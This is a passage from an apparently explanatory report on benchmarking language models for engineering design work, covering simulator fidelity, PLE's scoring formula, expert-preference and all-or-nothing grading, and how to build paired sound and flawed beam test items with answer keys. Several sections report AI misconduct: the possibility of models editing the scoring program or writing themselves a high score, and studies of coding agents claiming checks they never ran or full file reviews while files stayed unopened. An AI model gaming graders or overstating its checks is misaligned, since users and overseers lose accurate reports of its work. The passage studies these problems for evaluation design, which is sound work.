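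A simulator's fidelity might also affect which language model looks best. Frontier-Eng has two tasks on charging a battery quickly without damaging it, one with a simplified simulation of the battery and one with a more detailed simulation. The rank correlation between nine language models' results on the two tasks, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.10. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with the simplified battery and last with the detailed one. With nine language models and somewhat different scoring rules, this could be chance, but a buyer should be careful about choosing a language model from its results in one simulator.

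A simulation can also leave out a way for the design to fail. One EngDesign task asks for the diameter of a steel shaft that twists by no more than 0.05 radians under a given torque, and its published summary mentions no limit on stress. For a shaft 1 metre long and 100 millimetres thick, a twist of 0.05 radians produces a shear stress of

80,000 × 0.05 × 50 / 1,000 = 200 megapascals

where 80,000 megapascals is the shear stiffness of steel and 50 millimetres is the radius. Ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 145, so this shaft would pass the twist test and still be damaged. The review of the Miami bridge had the same kind of gap.

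Optimisation makes such gaps more dangerous. In two Frontier-Eng tasks, one on a flat truss and one on a tower, the goal is to find the lightest structure that satisfies the programmed limits. A cautious designer might leave spare material in many places, which could protect against a load nobody considered. A search for the lightest structure removes any material the limits don't require.

A long search can also find mistakes in the evaluator. In the crudest case, a model could edit the scoring program or write itself a high score. Chi and colleagues guard against this by making the evaluator read-only, running each design in an isolated directory and taking the score from the evaluator's own output. The one encryption task uses new random keys and messages, so a program cannot pass by storing the answers. For trusses, the evaluator recalculates the forces instead of using the submitted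 values. Chi and colleagues describe no actual attempts to cheat, so their work doesn't show how often models try. At least one weakness remains, because a steel tower task relies on the submission's own count of the evaluations it used.

These safeguards don't prevent a model from fitting its design to the test. The data-centre controller gets its final score on the same four scenarios the model used to improve it. A controller could do very well in those four and badly in an ordinary spring week, even if the model broke no rules. Running the finished controller on new scenarios would expose this.

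As with software tests, a passing design doesn't show that the model checked it. One model might calculate all four margins and times for the tank and choose K = 0.5, while another might pick 0.5 because it is a common value. EngDesign collects the model's reasoning, but the simulation uses only the design.

When a benchmark returns results and allows another attempt, the evaluator does much of the checking. In a separate experiment on 71 EngDesign tasks, o3 passed almost 60 per cent after ten rounds in which it saw its earlier designs, their scores and the logs. Improving a design from this feedback is useful, and may be all a company needs if its engineers simulate every design anyway, but somebody else had already decided what to simulate and which limits to apply.

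## Professional assignments graded as deliverables

A simulator can test a design once somebody has written out the requirements. In an engineering office, the requirements are often scattered through a folder of drawings, reports and emails, some of them out of date. The engineer has to find the requirements that apply and then issue a document that other people can use. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from assignments of this kind.

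The benchmark has 85 tasks: 30 in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. Each comes with a project folder of 61 files on average and 207 at most. The agent can open the files and run code, but it has no access to the internet or the grading criteria. It has six hours to produce files such as a memo, a calculation workbook or a 3D model.

### From a request to a graded memo

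Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one, a colleague writes that Section 2 of a cost estimate must be checked against the plans before the estimate goes to a surety broker. (A surety bond is a guarantee that pays out if someone fails to complete the work they promised.) The agent has to supply a corrected subtotal, a new bond figure, and a table of every changed quantity or price with the drawing sheet it came from. These go into a memo for the colleague's signature, saved as a Word file under a specified name.

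To check the estimate spreadsheet, the agent has to compare it with three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet set of plans and with a report on water levels in the drains, then apply the pricing rules it was given. The table of changes lets a reviewer look up each correction, so a good memo would be auditable as well as correct.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the finished memo and marks a list of yes-or-no items. One item is whether the memo states the corrected subtotal as $1,303,717.70. Key figures like this one have a weight of 10, and points of presentation have a weight of 1. The score is the total weight of the items passed divided by the total weight of all items.

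A memo can't fail on one item alone. Suppose a rubric covers four key figures and ten points of presentation, with a total weight of 50. A memo with the wrong subtotal, and therefore the wrong bond figure, could still score 60 per cent (30/50), even though the colleague couldn't send it to the broker.

### Tasks that a language model helped to write

The other 41 tasks began as briefs from practising engineers. Claude Opus 5 turned each brief into a full task, with a project folder based on real public documents, a grading program and a reference solution. A separate Claude Opus 5 agent then attempted the task, typically three times, without access to the grader. If its average score was above a target, the agent that had written the task used the logs to work out what had made the task easy, then tried to make it harder. Engineers reviewed the final version and could make it harder still.

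In one of these tasks, the agent gets a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets and has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers through the space above them. Every row of cabinets needs a connection, nothing may collide, and the routes should be short. A program checks the submitted model and gives it 0 if it contains a serious collision or leaves a row unconnected.

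Most of the co-authored tasks use a more lenient rule. Each of these tasks has about 30 constraints, which Han and colleagues divide into hard constraints for safety and feasibility and soft constraints for documentation and conventions. The agent must also list the requirements it applied, with the clause and value of each, and the grader checks this list against the source documents.

### The scoring formula

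The grader scores each item of a deliverable with

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

and the task's score is the average over its items. Here p is the share of all constraints that the item meets. G is 1 if it meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the design is than a naive one, meaning a design that complies but that nobody has tried to improve.

If the aim is the lowest cost, the grader first calculates O, the lowest cost that any compliant design could possibly have divided by the cost of the agent's design. Then

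O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

with negative values set to zero. Suppose no compliant design can cost less than $80,000, the naive design costs $100,000, and the agent's costs $90,000. O is 0.889 for the agent and 0.8 for the naive design, so O′ is 0.089/0.2 = 0.44. If the agent's design meets every constraint, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.67.

The table applies the formula to several designs for a task with 30 constraints. The first row uses p = 0.91, for comparison with the results below.

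| Design | p | G | O′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a hard constraint and meets 91 per cent of all constraints | 0.91 | 0 | any | 0.364 |
| Breaks one hard constraint and meets the other 29 | 0.967 | 0 | any | 0.387 |
| Meets every hard constraint, misses two soft ones, costs as much as the naive design | 0.933 | 1 | 0 | 0.373 |
| Meets every constraint, costs as much as the naive design | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
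| Meets every constraint, costs $90,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.667 |
| Meets every constraint at the lowest possible cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

G stops an agent from earning points for a cheap but unsafe design, as Han and colleagues intended. Without G, a design could score higher by leaving out a fire sprinkler to save money. An unsafe design always scores below 0.4, far less than a good safe design can earn.

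The formula barely separates an unsafe design from a safe, plain one. Their scores, 0.364 and 0.400, differ by less than 4 points out of 100, and two missing pieces of documentation can put the safe design behind one that breaks a single hard constraint. An engineer would reject the unsafe design and approve the safe one after fixing the paperwork. A few tasks may have no naive design to compare with. O_naive is then 0 and the problem largely disappears, since a compliant design at $100,000 would score 0.88.

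Averaging scores across items further obscures a broken constraint. If a deliverable has three perfect items and a fourth that scores 0.387 because it breaks a single hard constraint, the overall score is (3 + 0.387)/4 = 0.85. A buyer who saw that score might reasonably assume that the design needed only minor changes.

### Ninety-one per cent of the constraints

Han and colleagues tested 14 models in several harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6 per cent over all 85 tasks. Each task took it about an hour and cost $17.

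| Model, in its best harness | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2 |

Four older open-weight models scored below 7 per cent. The models near the top ranked differently than in mathematics. Gemini 4 Argon was slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on ArXivMath but 7 points behind it here.

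The study's most important result comes from the co-authored tasks, where Opus 5.5's items met 91 per cent of their constraints on average, but only 41.3 per cent of the items met every hard constraint. More than half were therefore unsafe or infeasible by the benchmark's definition, even though the average alone would have looked excellent.

The two figures are easy to reconcile. If a design had nine hard constraints and an independent 91 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all nine with probability

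0.91⁹ = 0.43

If a design has nine hard constraints and an agent meets each one independently, it must meet each about 99 per cent of the time to produce an acceptable design nine times in ten. Real constraints are not independent, since one wrong load can break several at once, but this calculation shows why meeting a high share of constraints is weak evidence that a design is acceptable.

The average score also doesn't show how much of it came from unsafe designs. An agent that met 91 per cent of the constraints but broke a hard one in every design would score 36.4 per cent under the formula. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.0 on the co-authored tasks, less than 12 points higher, though this comparison is rough because four of the 41 tasks use their own scoring rules. The 41.3 per cent figure is much more useful for deciding whether to trust the designs.

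### How far to trust the PLE results

The 41.3 per cent figure comes entirely from tasks that entered the benchmark only after Claude Opus 5 did badly on them. Hardening tasks this way lowers the scores of similar models, so the figure does not estimate how often Opus 5.5 would break a hard constraint in ordinary work. The hardening probably does not fully explain the low scores, because Opus 5.5 averaged only 53.1 per cent on the tasks that engineers wrote alone, which were not hardened. Those tasks have no hard constraints, however, so they can't confirm the gap between 91 and 41.3.

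Using Claude models to build and judge the tasks could distort the ranking in either direction. Hardening the tasks against Opus 5 targets weaknesses that its close relatives may share, which could lower their scores. But Opus 5.5 also marked its own work on the rubric items, which could raise its score. When Han and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon mark the 44 rubric-graded tasks instead, Gemini's score rose by 3.6 points and Opus 5.5's by 1.3. Those tasks make up about half of the benchmark, so the 2.3-point difference amounts to 1.2 points overall. That is too little to explain Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini, but enough to matter in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which was only 2.3 points behind Opus 5.5.

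The judges agreed with each other on more than 95 per cent of the items, which suggests that they marked consistently but doesn't show that engineers would have given the same marks.

Scores on single tasks are also unreliable. Opus 5.5's overall average in Claude Code hardly changed between three runs (52.0, 49.3 and 50.6). But across the seven harnesses, its best and worst scores in three runs of the same task in the same harness differed by 15 points on average, and by 30 or more in 105 of 595 cases. A company that tries an agent on one sample project will learn very little about how it would do on the next.

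Finally, PLE has no human score for comparison. An engineer with an hour and 61 unfamiliar files would also miss things, and nobody knows whether a typical engineer would score 60 or 95 per cent.

### Deliverables compared with a professional's

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared models directly with professionals. People in 44 occupations, including industrial engineers, supplied tasks based on their own work and a deliverable for each. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the human and model deliverables without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

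That figure is now old. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own system, gave a score of 78.8 in August 2026, although the grading may have differed.

Asking experts which deliverable they prefer requires no list of constraints, and an expert can object to something that no rubric anticipated. But the result records only the preference. Claude Opus 4.1 won more often than GPT-5, although Claude stood out for layout and formatting and GPT-5 for accuracy. Someone choosing a model to size cables would want to give accuracy more weight. The experts' average agreement with each other was also only 71 per cent.

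A narrow loss counts the same as a dangerous one, so Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They considered about 29 per cent unfit for use, including about 3 per cent that would have been catastrophic, for example because they could cause physical harm.

Even a few catastrophic errors can cancel the savings. By the study's estimates, a task costs $361 if a professional does it alone, and about $306 if the professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes it when necessary. That saves $55. If GPT-5 loses 61 per cent of the time, 3 per cent of those losses are catastrophic, and the reviewer overlooks one catastrophe in ten, then the saving disappears once a catastrophe costs more than

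55 / (0.61 × 0.03 × 0.1) ≈ $30,000

Many engineering failures cost far more. The sum leaves out catastrophic mistakes by the human, and counting them would make the model look better. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophes.

The researchers also found that GPT-5 often didn't inspect its own work unless told to. When a prompt required it to convert each document to images and look at them, the share of agents that did so rose from 15 to 97 per cent, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. These checks were mostly about layout. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts and left out context, such as where to find the data.

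### All-or-nothing grading

Mercor, the company that recruited PLE's engineers, had earlier built *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its grading rule is stricter, since an agent passes a task only if its output meets every criterion in the rubric, all of which the experts considered essential. In January 2026 the best agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, met an average of 39.5 per cent of the criteria per task but passed only 24.0 per cent of the tasks. The gap between criteria met and tasks passed is wider in PLE, partly because its co-authored tasks have about 30 constraints each, compared with about four criteria per task in APEX-Agents.

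APEX-Agents contains no engineering tasks, and only 58 of its 480 tasks require the agent to produce a file. The others end in a message, such as a ratio rounded to two decimal places. Its instructions require the agent to attempt the task and forbid it from asking for clarification. This makes grading easier, but it prevents the agent from treating a missing input as an open item.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule to structural analysis. The agent has to turn a request into a computer model of the structure, run the analysis and report the results. The benchmark also includes requests with missing or conflicting information, where the correct response may be to ask a question and not run anything.

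Nine language models first attempted the 50 standard tasks with only general guidance. Their structural models passed the basic file check in 87.0 per cent of attempts, but matched the reference in only 25.0 per cent and passed every test in 22.0 per cent. Most of the failures were therefore files that opened properly but described the wrong structure. With specialized instructions and checks for each type of structure, the same language models passed every test in 82.9 per cent of attempts. A company could apparently gain more from a good workflow than from a better language model, at least on well-specified problems like these.

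The grader requires the agent's structural model to match a reference, so it might fail an engineer who modelled the same frame in a different but valid way. All-or-nothing scoring also gives the same zero for an unsafe column and a missing entry in the report. PLE avoids this second problem by separating hard constraints from soft ones, but it lets a design keep too many points after failing a hard constraint.

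### What engineers say they do

Models rarely work unsupervised in engineering offices. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), published by an American association of engineering firms, says that AI outputs need rigorous verification and that the licensed engineer remains responsible for the decisions. If engineers catch designs that break a hard constraint, a model with a low PLE score wastes their time more than it creates danger.

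The evidence that engineers check AI results by hand is thin. According to Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89 per cent of respondents trust AI results only after checking them by hand. While 71 per cent said that AI saves time, only 9 per cent thought it improves accuracy. But Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that the survey covered just over 400 people, including students. The respondents described their own habits, and most people would rather say that they check their work. Omni Calculator may also have a commercial interest in the results because it makes calculators.

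Survey estimates of how many engineers use these tools vary. ASCE (2025) describes a survey of 1,000 people in architecture, engineering and construction, 27 per cent of whom used them. NCSEA's *A Transformative Era* found that almost 30 per cent of the respondents to a structural engineering survey used AI at least weekly. The groups and questions were different, so the figures don't show a trend.

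*Controlling Context* (2025) reports interviews with 10 hardware and 7 software engineers who used their employer's AI tools heavily. It treats accuracy as something engineers establish through their tools and "rituals of verification", not just as a property of the model's output. The interviewees were enthusiasts with about six months' experience of the tools, and interviews cannot show how many errors they missed. None of these sources measures how often engineers' checks catch a model's mistakes, which is what a company would most need to know.

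### Checks that agents report

A reviewer with little time may rely on the agent's own account of what it checked. The best evidence on whether those accounts are true comes from programming, where researchers can compare them with a log of every command. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* sensibly defines a check as obtaining outside evidence about an existing candidate solution, for instance by running it, so writing "looks correct" does not count.

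Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In a separate collection of 339 such claims that users had challenged, only 6 per cent misreported the outcome of a check. Agents much more often overstated what their work had achieved, sometimes after a genuine check. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze at the next attempt. Louis Berger's certification of the Miami bridge had a similar fault.

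Some agents vouch for work they have not tested. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine final reports that the record did not support. Six of these concerned newly built programs, and in four of the six the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, had changed a file after its last test. An engineer who alters a beam after checking it makes the same mistake. The record did not contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

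File review is closer to PLE, where the agent has to find the governing documents among dozens of others. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a full review in 53 per cent of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 28 per cent. Agents missed 58 per cent of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32 per cent in runs where they opened every file.

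These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require tedious reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports lower rates on small programming tasks. In 12 attempts, most of the 14 agent configurations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst two did so twice.

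An honest report that a check passed may still be weak evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages, and 74 per cent of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 53 per cent of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50 per cent of all stages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) likewise found no clear association between running a project's tests and fewer silent misses.

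There is almost no comparable evidence for engineering calculations. PLE's graders read the files an agent delivers, not the log of what it did. If an agent writes in a memo that it checked a beam's deflection, the grader can compare the stated value with the limit, but it gives the same mark whether the agent calculated that value or guessed it correctly.

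## How to build an evaluation that measures both

An evaluation for engineering work has to measure whether a model can solve a sound problem and whether it notices a flawed one, and it has to report the two results separately. The steel beam that was strong enough but sagged too much is a good test item because small changes to the question produce a sound version and an impossible one.

### One beam and two catalogues

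The beam has the same supports, steel, 8-metre span and load of 10 kilonewtons per metre as before. The limits are again 165 megapascals for stress and 22.2 millimetres for deflection under the full load. The model must choose the lightest section that meets both limits from a catalogue in which every section is 400 millimetres deep. The catalogue gives only the first three columns of the table below.

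| Section | Second moment of area (cm⁴) | Section modulus (cm³) | Stress (MPa) | Deflection (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 500 | 160 | 25.4 |
| B | 11,000 | 550 | 145 | 23.1 |
| C | 12,000 | 600 | 133 | 21.2 |

All three sections are strong enough, but only C is stiff enough. A model that checks only the stress will choose A, so an answer of A suggests that the model didn't check stiffness.

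For the flawed version, the test designer removes C. Nothing left in the catalogue complies, so the right reply is to report this and choose nothing. A helpful reply would add that the beam needs a second moment of area of at least 11,430 cm⁴.

In this first draft, the flawed catalogue is shorter than the sound one, which could reveal the flaw to a model that has seen a few pairs. Replacing C with a section of 10,500 cm⁴, which sags 24.2 millimetres, avoids this. A model could also pass the sound version by always choosing the largest section, so other pairs need catalogues in which the largest section complies but is heavier than necessary.

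The wording matters even more. The question has to state that the deflection limit covers the full load. If the limit applied only to the imposed load, as it does in many building codes, even A could comply, and the "flawed" version would have a correct answer. To avoid such ambiguity, Yang and Wang solved each of their harder problems under every alternative reading they had identified, and kept a problem only if the answers were nearly the same.

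They also discarded problems that were within 5 per cent of a dividing line. The beam problem would narrowly fail this rule, since B exceeds the deflection limit by 3.9 per cent and C is 4.8 per cent below it. The rule is sensible here because many textbooks give the stiffness of steel as 200 gigapascals instead of 210, and with that value C sags 22.2 millimetres, which is exactly the limit. Changing B to 10,800 cm⁴ and C to 12,100 cm⁴ would give deflections of 23.5 and 21.0 millimetres, far enough from the limit to pass.

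### The reply and the grader

Naser and colleagues argue that automatic checking is fragile without a strict reply format, because superficial differences in formatting can change the results. The model should therefore fill in a short record with fixed fields, in addition to any explanation it writes. For the original catalogue, good records would look like this:

| Field | Sound version | Flawed version |
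|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Span, load, stiffness and both limits, with units and sources | The same |
| Assumptions | The ends can rotate freely | The same |
| Checks | C: 133 ≤ 165 MPa; 21.2 ≤ 22.2 mm | B, the stiffest: 145 ≤ 165 MPa; 23.1 > 22.2 mm |
| Status | Complies | None complies |
| Choice | C | Empty |

The answer key contains the status, the choice and the stress and deflection of every section. The grader looks up the chosen section and calculates its stress and deflection itself, so a model gains nothing by reporting a false value. If the section breaks either limit, the design scores zero. This hard-constraint gate is stricter than the PLE formula, under which an unsafe design could earn almost 0.4. A compliant design scores

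mass of the lightest compliant section / mass of the chosen section

If the catalogue also had a compliant section D that was 25 per cent heavier than C, choosing D would score 1/1.25 = 0.8. Choosing A would score 0, although A is lighter.

Some benchmarks already have such gates. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests models, an agent gets no credit for an office automation task if it violates a guardrail. In one of the company's coding tests, failing any blocking check results in a score of zero.

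The grader compares the values in the "checks" field with its own and reports the result separately. A model that chooses C but gives a deflection of 12 millimetres has chosen the right section despite a wrong calculation, and averaging the two marks would hide the error.

The grader needs testing too. It should pass the reference reply and fail A, B and an empty record. Wu and colleagues tested their feasibility proofs by changing one number at a time in acceptable answers, and the proof checker rejected all ten altered versions. They also removed two rules that had wrongly flagged valid answers.

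### Separate scores for solving and rejecting

With many such pairs, the evaluation should report four numbers: sound versions solved, flawed versions rejected, false alarms, and joint successes. A sound version counts as solved only if the model chooses the lightest compliant section. The table uses four imaginary models and 100 pairs to show why one number is not enough.

| Model | Solved | Rejected | False alarms | Joint successes |
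|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Solves every sound problem but never rejects | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects half of all problems at random, solves the other sound ones | 50 | 50 | 50 | about 25 |
| Usually does both | 90 | 90 | 2 | 80 to 90 |

An average of the solving and rejection scores would give each of the first three models 50 per cent. The joint success rate, which counts a pair only if the model succeeds on both halves, is zero for the first two. A model that rejects a share q of all problems at random and solves the rest has a joint success rate of q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4.

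The last model has 90 joint successes if its ten failures to solve and ten failures to reject are in the same ten pairs, and 80 if they are all in different pairs.

A buyer still needs the other three numbers to find the cause of a low joint score. The evaluation should also record whether the model names the actual flaw in a rejection, such as the deflection of the stiffest section. Otherwise it would credit refusals like those of gpt-oss-120b, which cited only the difficulty of the arithmetic.

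### Whether the answer key is right

All of these scores depend on problems being correctly labeled as sound or flawed. Audits of two demanding benchmarks show how risky it is to assume that they are.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review each problem, answer and worked solution, and ran several language models eight times each on every question. Internal experts then decided which questions were usable. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections before a final review. The reviewers found that 668 questions were sound as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, so the share of questions with a wrong problem or answer was smaller than these figures might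 suggest.

The corrections raised scores substantially. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4 to 43.3 per cent overall, and from 14.4 to 52.5 per cent on the questions whose problem or answer had changed. Part of this gain may come from the correction method, since the models' answers helped identify suspicious questions and suggest corrections. The errors distorted the ranking much less than the scores, since the seven models in the results table stayed in the same order, apart from a tie that the corrections broke.

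One of the faulty questions was accidentally a flawed twin. It was a chemistry problem whose incorrect molecular masses made its equations impossible to satisfy. Under the original scoring, a model would have got no credit for pointing this out.

Engineering questions were especially hard to audit. Experts could confirm as valid only about a quarter of the problem statements that did not pass the first review, and they marked most of the others uncertain rather than wrong. Zhai and colleagues then limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could check the corrections more reliably. Engineering benchmark writers should therefore have the answer keys verified while they are still writing the benchmark.

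Reviewers probably missed some of the errors because they had too little time. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an earlier audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research. The 29 per cent includes misleading answers as well as wrong ones. In the benchmark's original review, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

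FrontierMath's error rate was also much higher than expected. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7 per cent. In the 2026 revision, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total six times what that estimate implied.

Much smaller error rates can still spoil a paired test. If 5 per cent of the sound problems and 5 per cent of the flawed ones have wrong keys, and the errors are independent, a perfect model can achieve joint success on only

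0.95 × 0.95 = 90 per cent

of the pairs. Such a test could not show that a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

The simplest protection is to solve every problem with two independent methods. For the beam, one could be the textbook formula and the other a finite element program, which divides the beam into short pieces and solves for all of them together. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about the physics. Yang and Wang's two methods solved the same underlying equations, so they could agree even if those equations were unsuitable. The turbine disks and shrink fits had no outside check.

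An engineer should therefore solve each problem from the text alone before seeing the answer key. This can expose an ambiguous load or an unstated assumption about the supports, which two programs written by the same author would probably share. Strong language models should also attempt every problem several times, and a person should examine each disagreement. The models' stated confidence may help that person decide what to examine first. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, models' confidence rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points on average.

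### How many problems are enough

Suppose a model rejects about 90 per cent of flawed problems, and a buyer wants to know the true rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3

so the test needs 139 flawed problems. With their sound twins, that makes 278 problems.

A set of 30 pairs is much less precise. A model that rejects 27 of 30 flawed problems could have a true rate from about 74 to 97 per cent. Even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of 89 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than one flaw in 100, the buyer would need to test it on 299 flawed problems and find no misses, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

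Comparing two models can take even more flawed problems. Suppose their true rejection rates are 90 and 85 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the test needs about 680 flawed problems per model if the models get different problems. If both get the same problems and their results differ on only 10 per cent of them, about 310 are enough.

These numbers assume that the problems are independent, which variations on the same beam are not. In its first run on the harder set, Opus 5 rejected all 18 flawed problems about strips, disks and shafts, but only 5 of the 12 about beams. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of problems by

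1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of problems of each kind and ρ is the correlation between results on problems of the same kind. If 139 problems come from only five kinds and ρ is 0.3, they provide as much information as about 15 independent problems. With 70 kinds and about two problems of each, they would be worth about 107.

Yang and Wang acknowledge this limit in their own comparisons. Sonnet 5.5 rejected more flawed problems than Sonnet 5 in all five families. But if the two models were equally good, one of them would still win all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25 per cent, so even winning all five is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Writing new kinds of flaw is therefore much more useful than generating hundreds of beams with different numbers.

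### Repeated runs, private problems and cost

A single run also hides inconsistency. GPT-6 Sol solved 23 of Yang and Wang's 25 ordinary problems in its first run, but it solved only 16 in every one of its three runs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. For a company that runs the same kind of calculation every day, the gap between 16 and 25 matters much more than the gap between 23 and 25.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar gap on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts correctly, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and four related versions of a task. The Google researchers chose tasks that at least one of five models had failed during development, so these figures do not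 describe easy tasks in general. They are still a good reason to report how often a model succeeds on every attempt.

Repeating a test doesn't replace writing more problems. If a model always misses the same flaw, three runs give little more information than one. Artificial Analysis repeats most of its small tests three or five times and runs its largest ones, which have 657 to 3,000 questions, once. A buyer should also rerun the test whenever the model or the service changes, and occasionally without an announced change, because of results like the retest of Opus 5.

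Some of the problems should stay private, or developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of the others, but Epoch AI holds back some solutions and some of the hardest problems for comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it solved 55 per cent of the held-out problems and 25 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

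A small private set can detect only large effects. The private set for the first three tiers had 53 problems, so only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more would have been significant. Keeping problems private also doesn't prevent every shortcut. On one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found an old paper that let it skip much of the work.

A program can easily generate private copies of the beam problem with new spans and loads, and Yang and Wang keep a private set of this kind. However, a model trained on the public version may have learned to check only the deflection of beams. The private set should therefore contain kinds of flaw that never appear in the public one.

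The cost of running the evaluation depends mostly on the model and the length of the task. Running 278 problems three times with an instruction to check and three times without it produces 1,668 replies. Wu and colleagues paid between $2.54 and $273 for one pass through 18 long modelling problems, or about $0.14 to $15 per problem. At those prices, the replies would cost about $235 to $25,000. The bill would probably be lower, because a beam question is much shorter than a modelling competition problem. The time of the engineers who review the problems could easily cost more than the replies.

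### Exact keys or realistic tasks

The beam question has an exact answer because it supplies every load and limit. Real projects rarely supply all of these, and as tasks become more realistic, competent people start to disagree about the answer. One of Wu and colleagues' problems asks whether momentum affects tennis matches. Ten prize-winning papers concluded that it does, and an eleventh concluded that it doesn't. A model that agrees with the majority scores 0.909, and one that agrees with the eleventh paper scores 0.091. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects the choice of statistical test more than the quality of the modelling, and they leave such tasks out of their main rankings.

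The beam task can be made more realistic and still have an exact answer key. The span could be on a drawing, the load in a spreadsheet and the deflection limit in an email that replaces an older specification. The evaluation's designer knows the right answer because they built the files around it. But each added document can introduce another reasonable interpretation, so engineers need to review the whole folder as well as the calculation. A good evaluation would combine many short pairs, which measure rates precisely, with a smaller number of realistic assignments.

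### Asking for checks or waiting for them

In the beam's record, the field name "checks" and the status "none complies" are both hints that the model should check something. Yang and Wang measured how strong such hints can be by giving five Claude models nine of the flawed problems under different conditions.

| Prompt and status | Flawed problems rejected (of 45) |
|---|---|
| No instruction to check; "cannot solve" | 18 |
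| Instruction to check; "cannot solve" | 43 |
| No instruction to check; "flawed", with a type of defect | 43 |
| Instruction to check; "flawed", with a type of defect | 44 |

The second and third results were collected about a day and a half after the others, so the table doesn't prove that the two hints are equally effective. But either hint alone brought rejection close to the maximum. The hints can also do harm. With both hints, GPT-5.5 still rejected all nine flawed problems, but its false alarms rose from zero to two and its joint successes fell from seven to four.

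A designer should therefore run the test both ways. In the plain version, the model would give only its choice and a brief explanation, with permission to leave the choice empty. That permission is a small hint, but without it the model has no way to reject the problem in the required format. The version with the full record would show how well the model checks when asked. A company that writes its own prompts can rely mainly on the full-record result, but the plain result is more relevant if its engineers will type questions into an ordinary chat window.

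### Credit for errors caught

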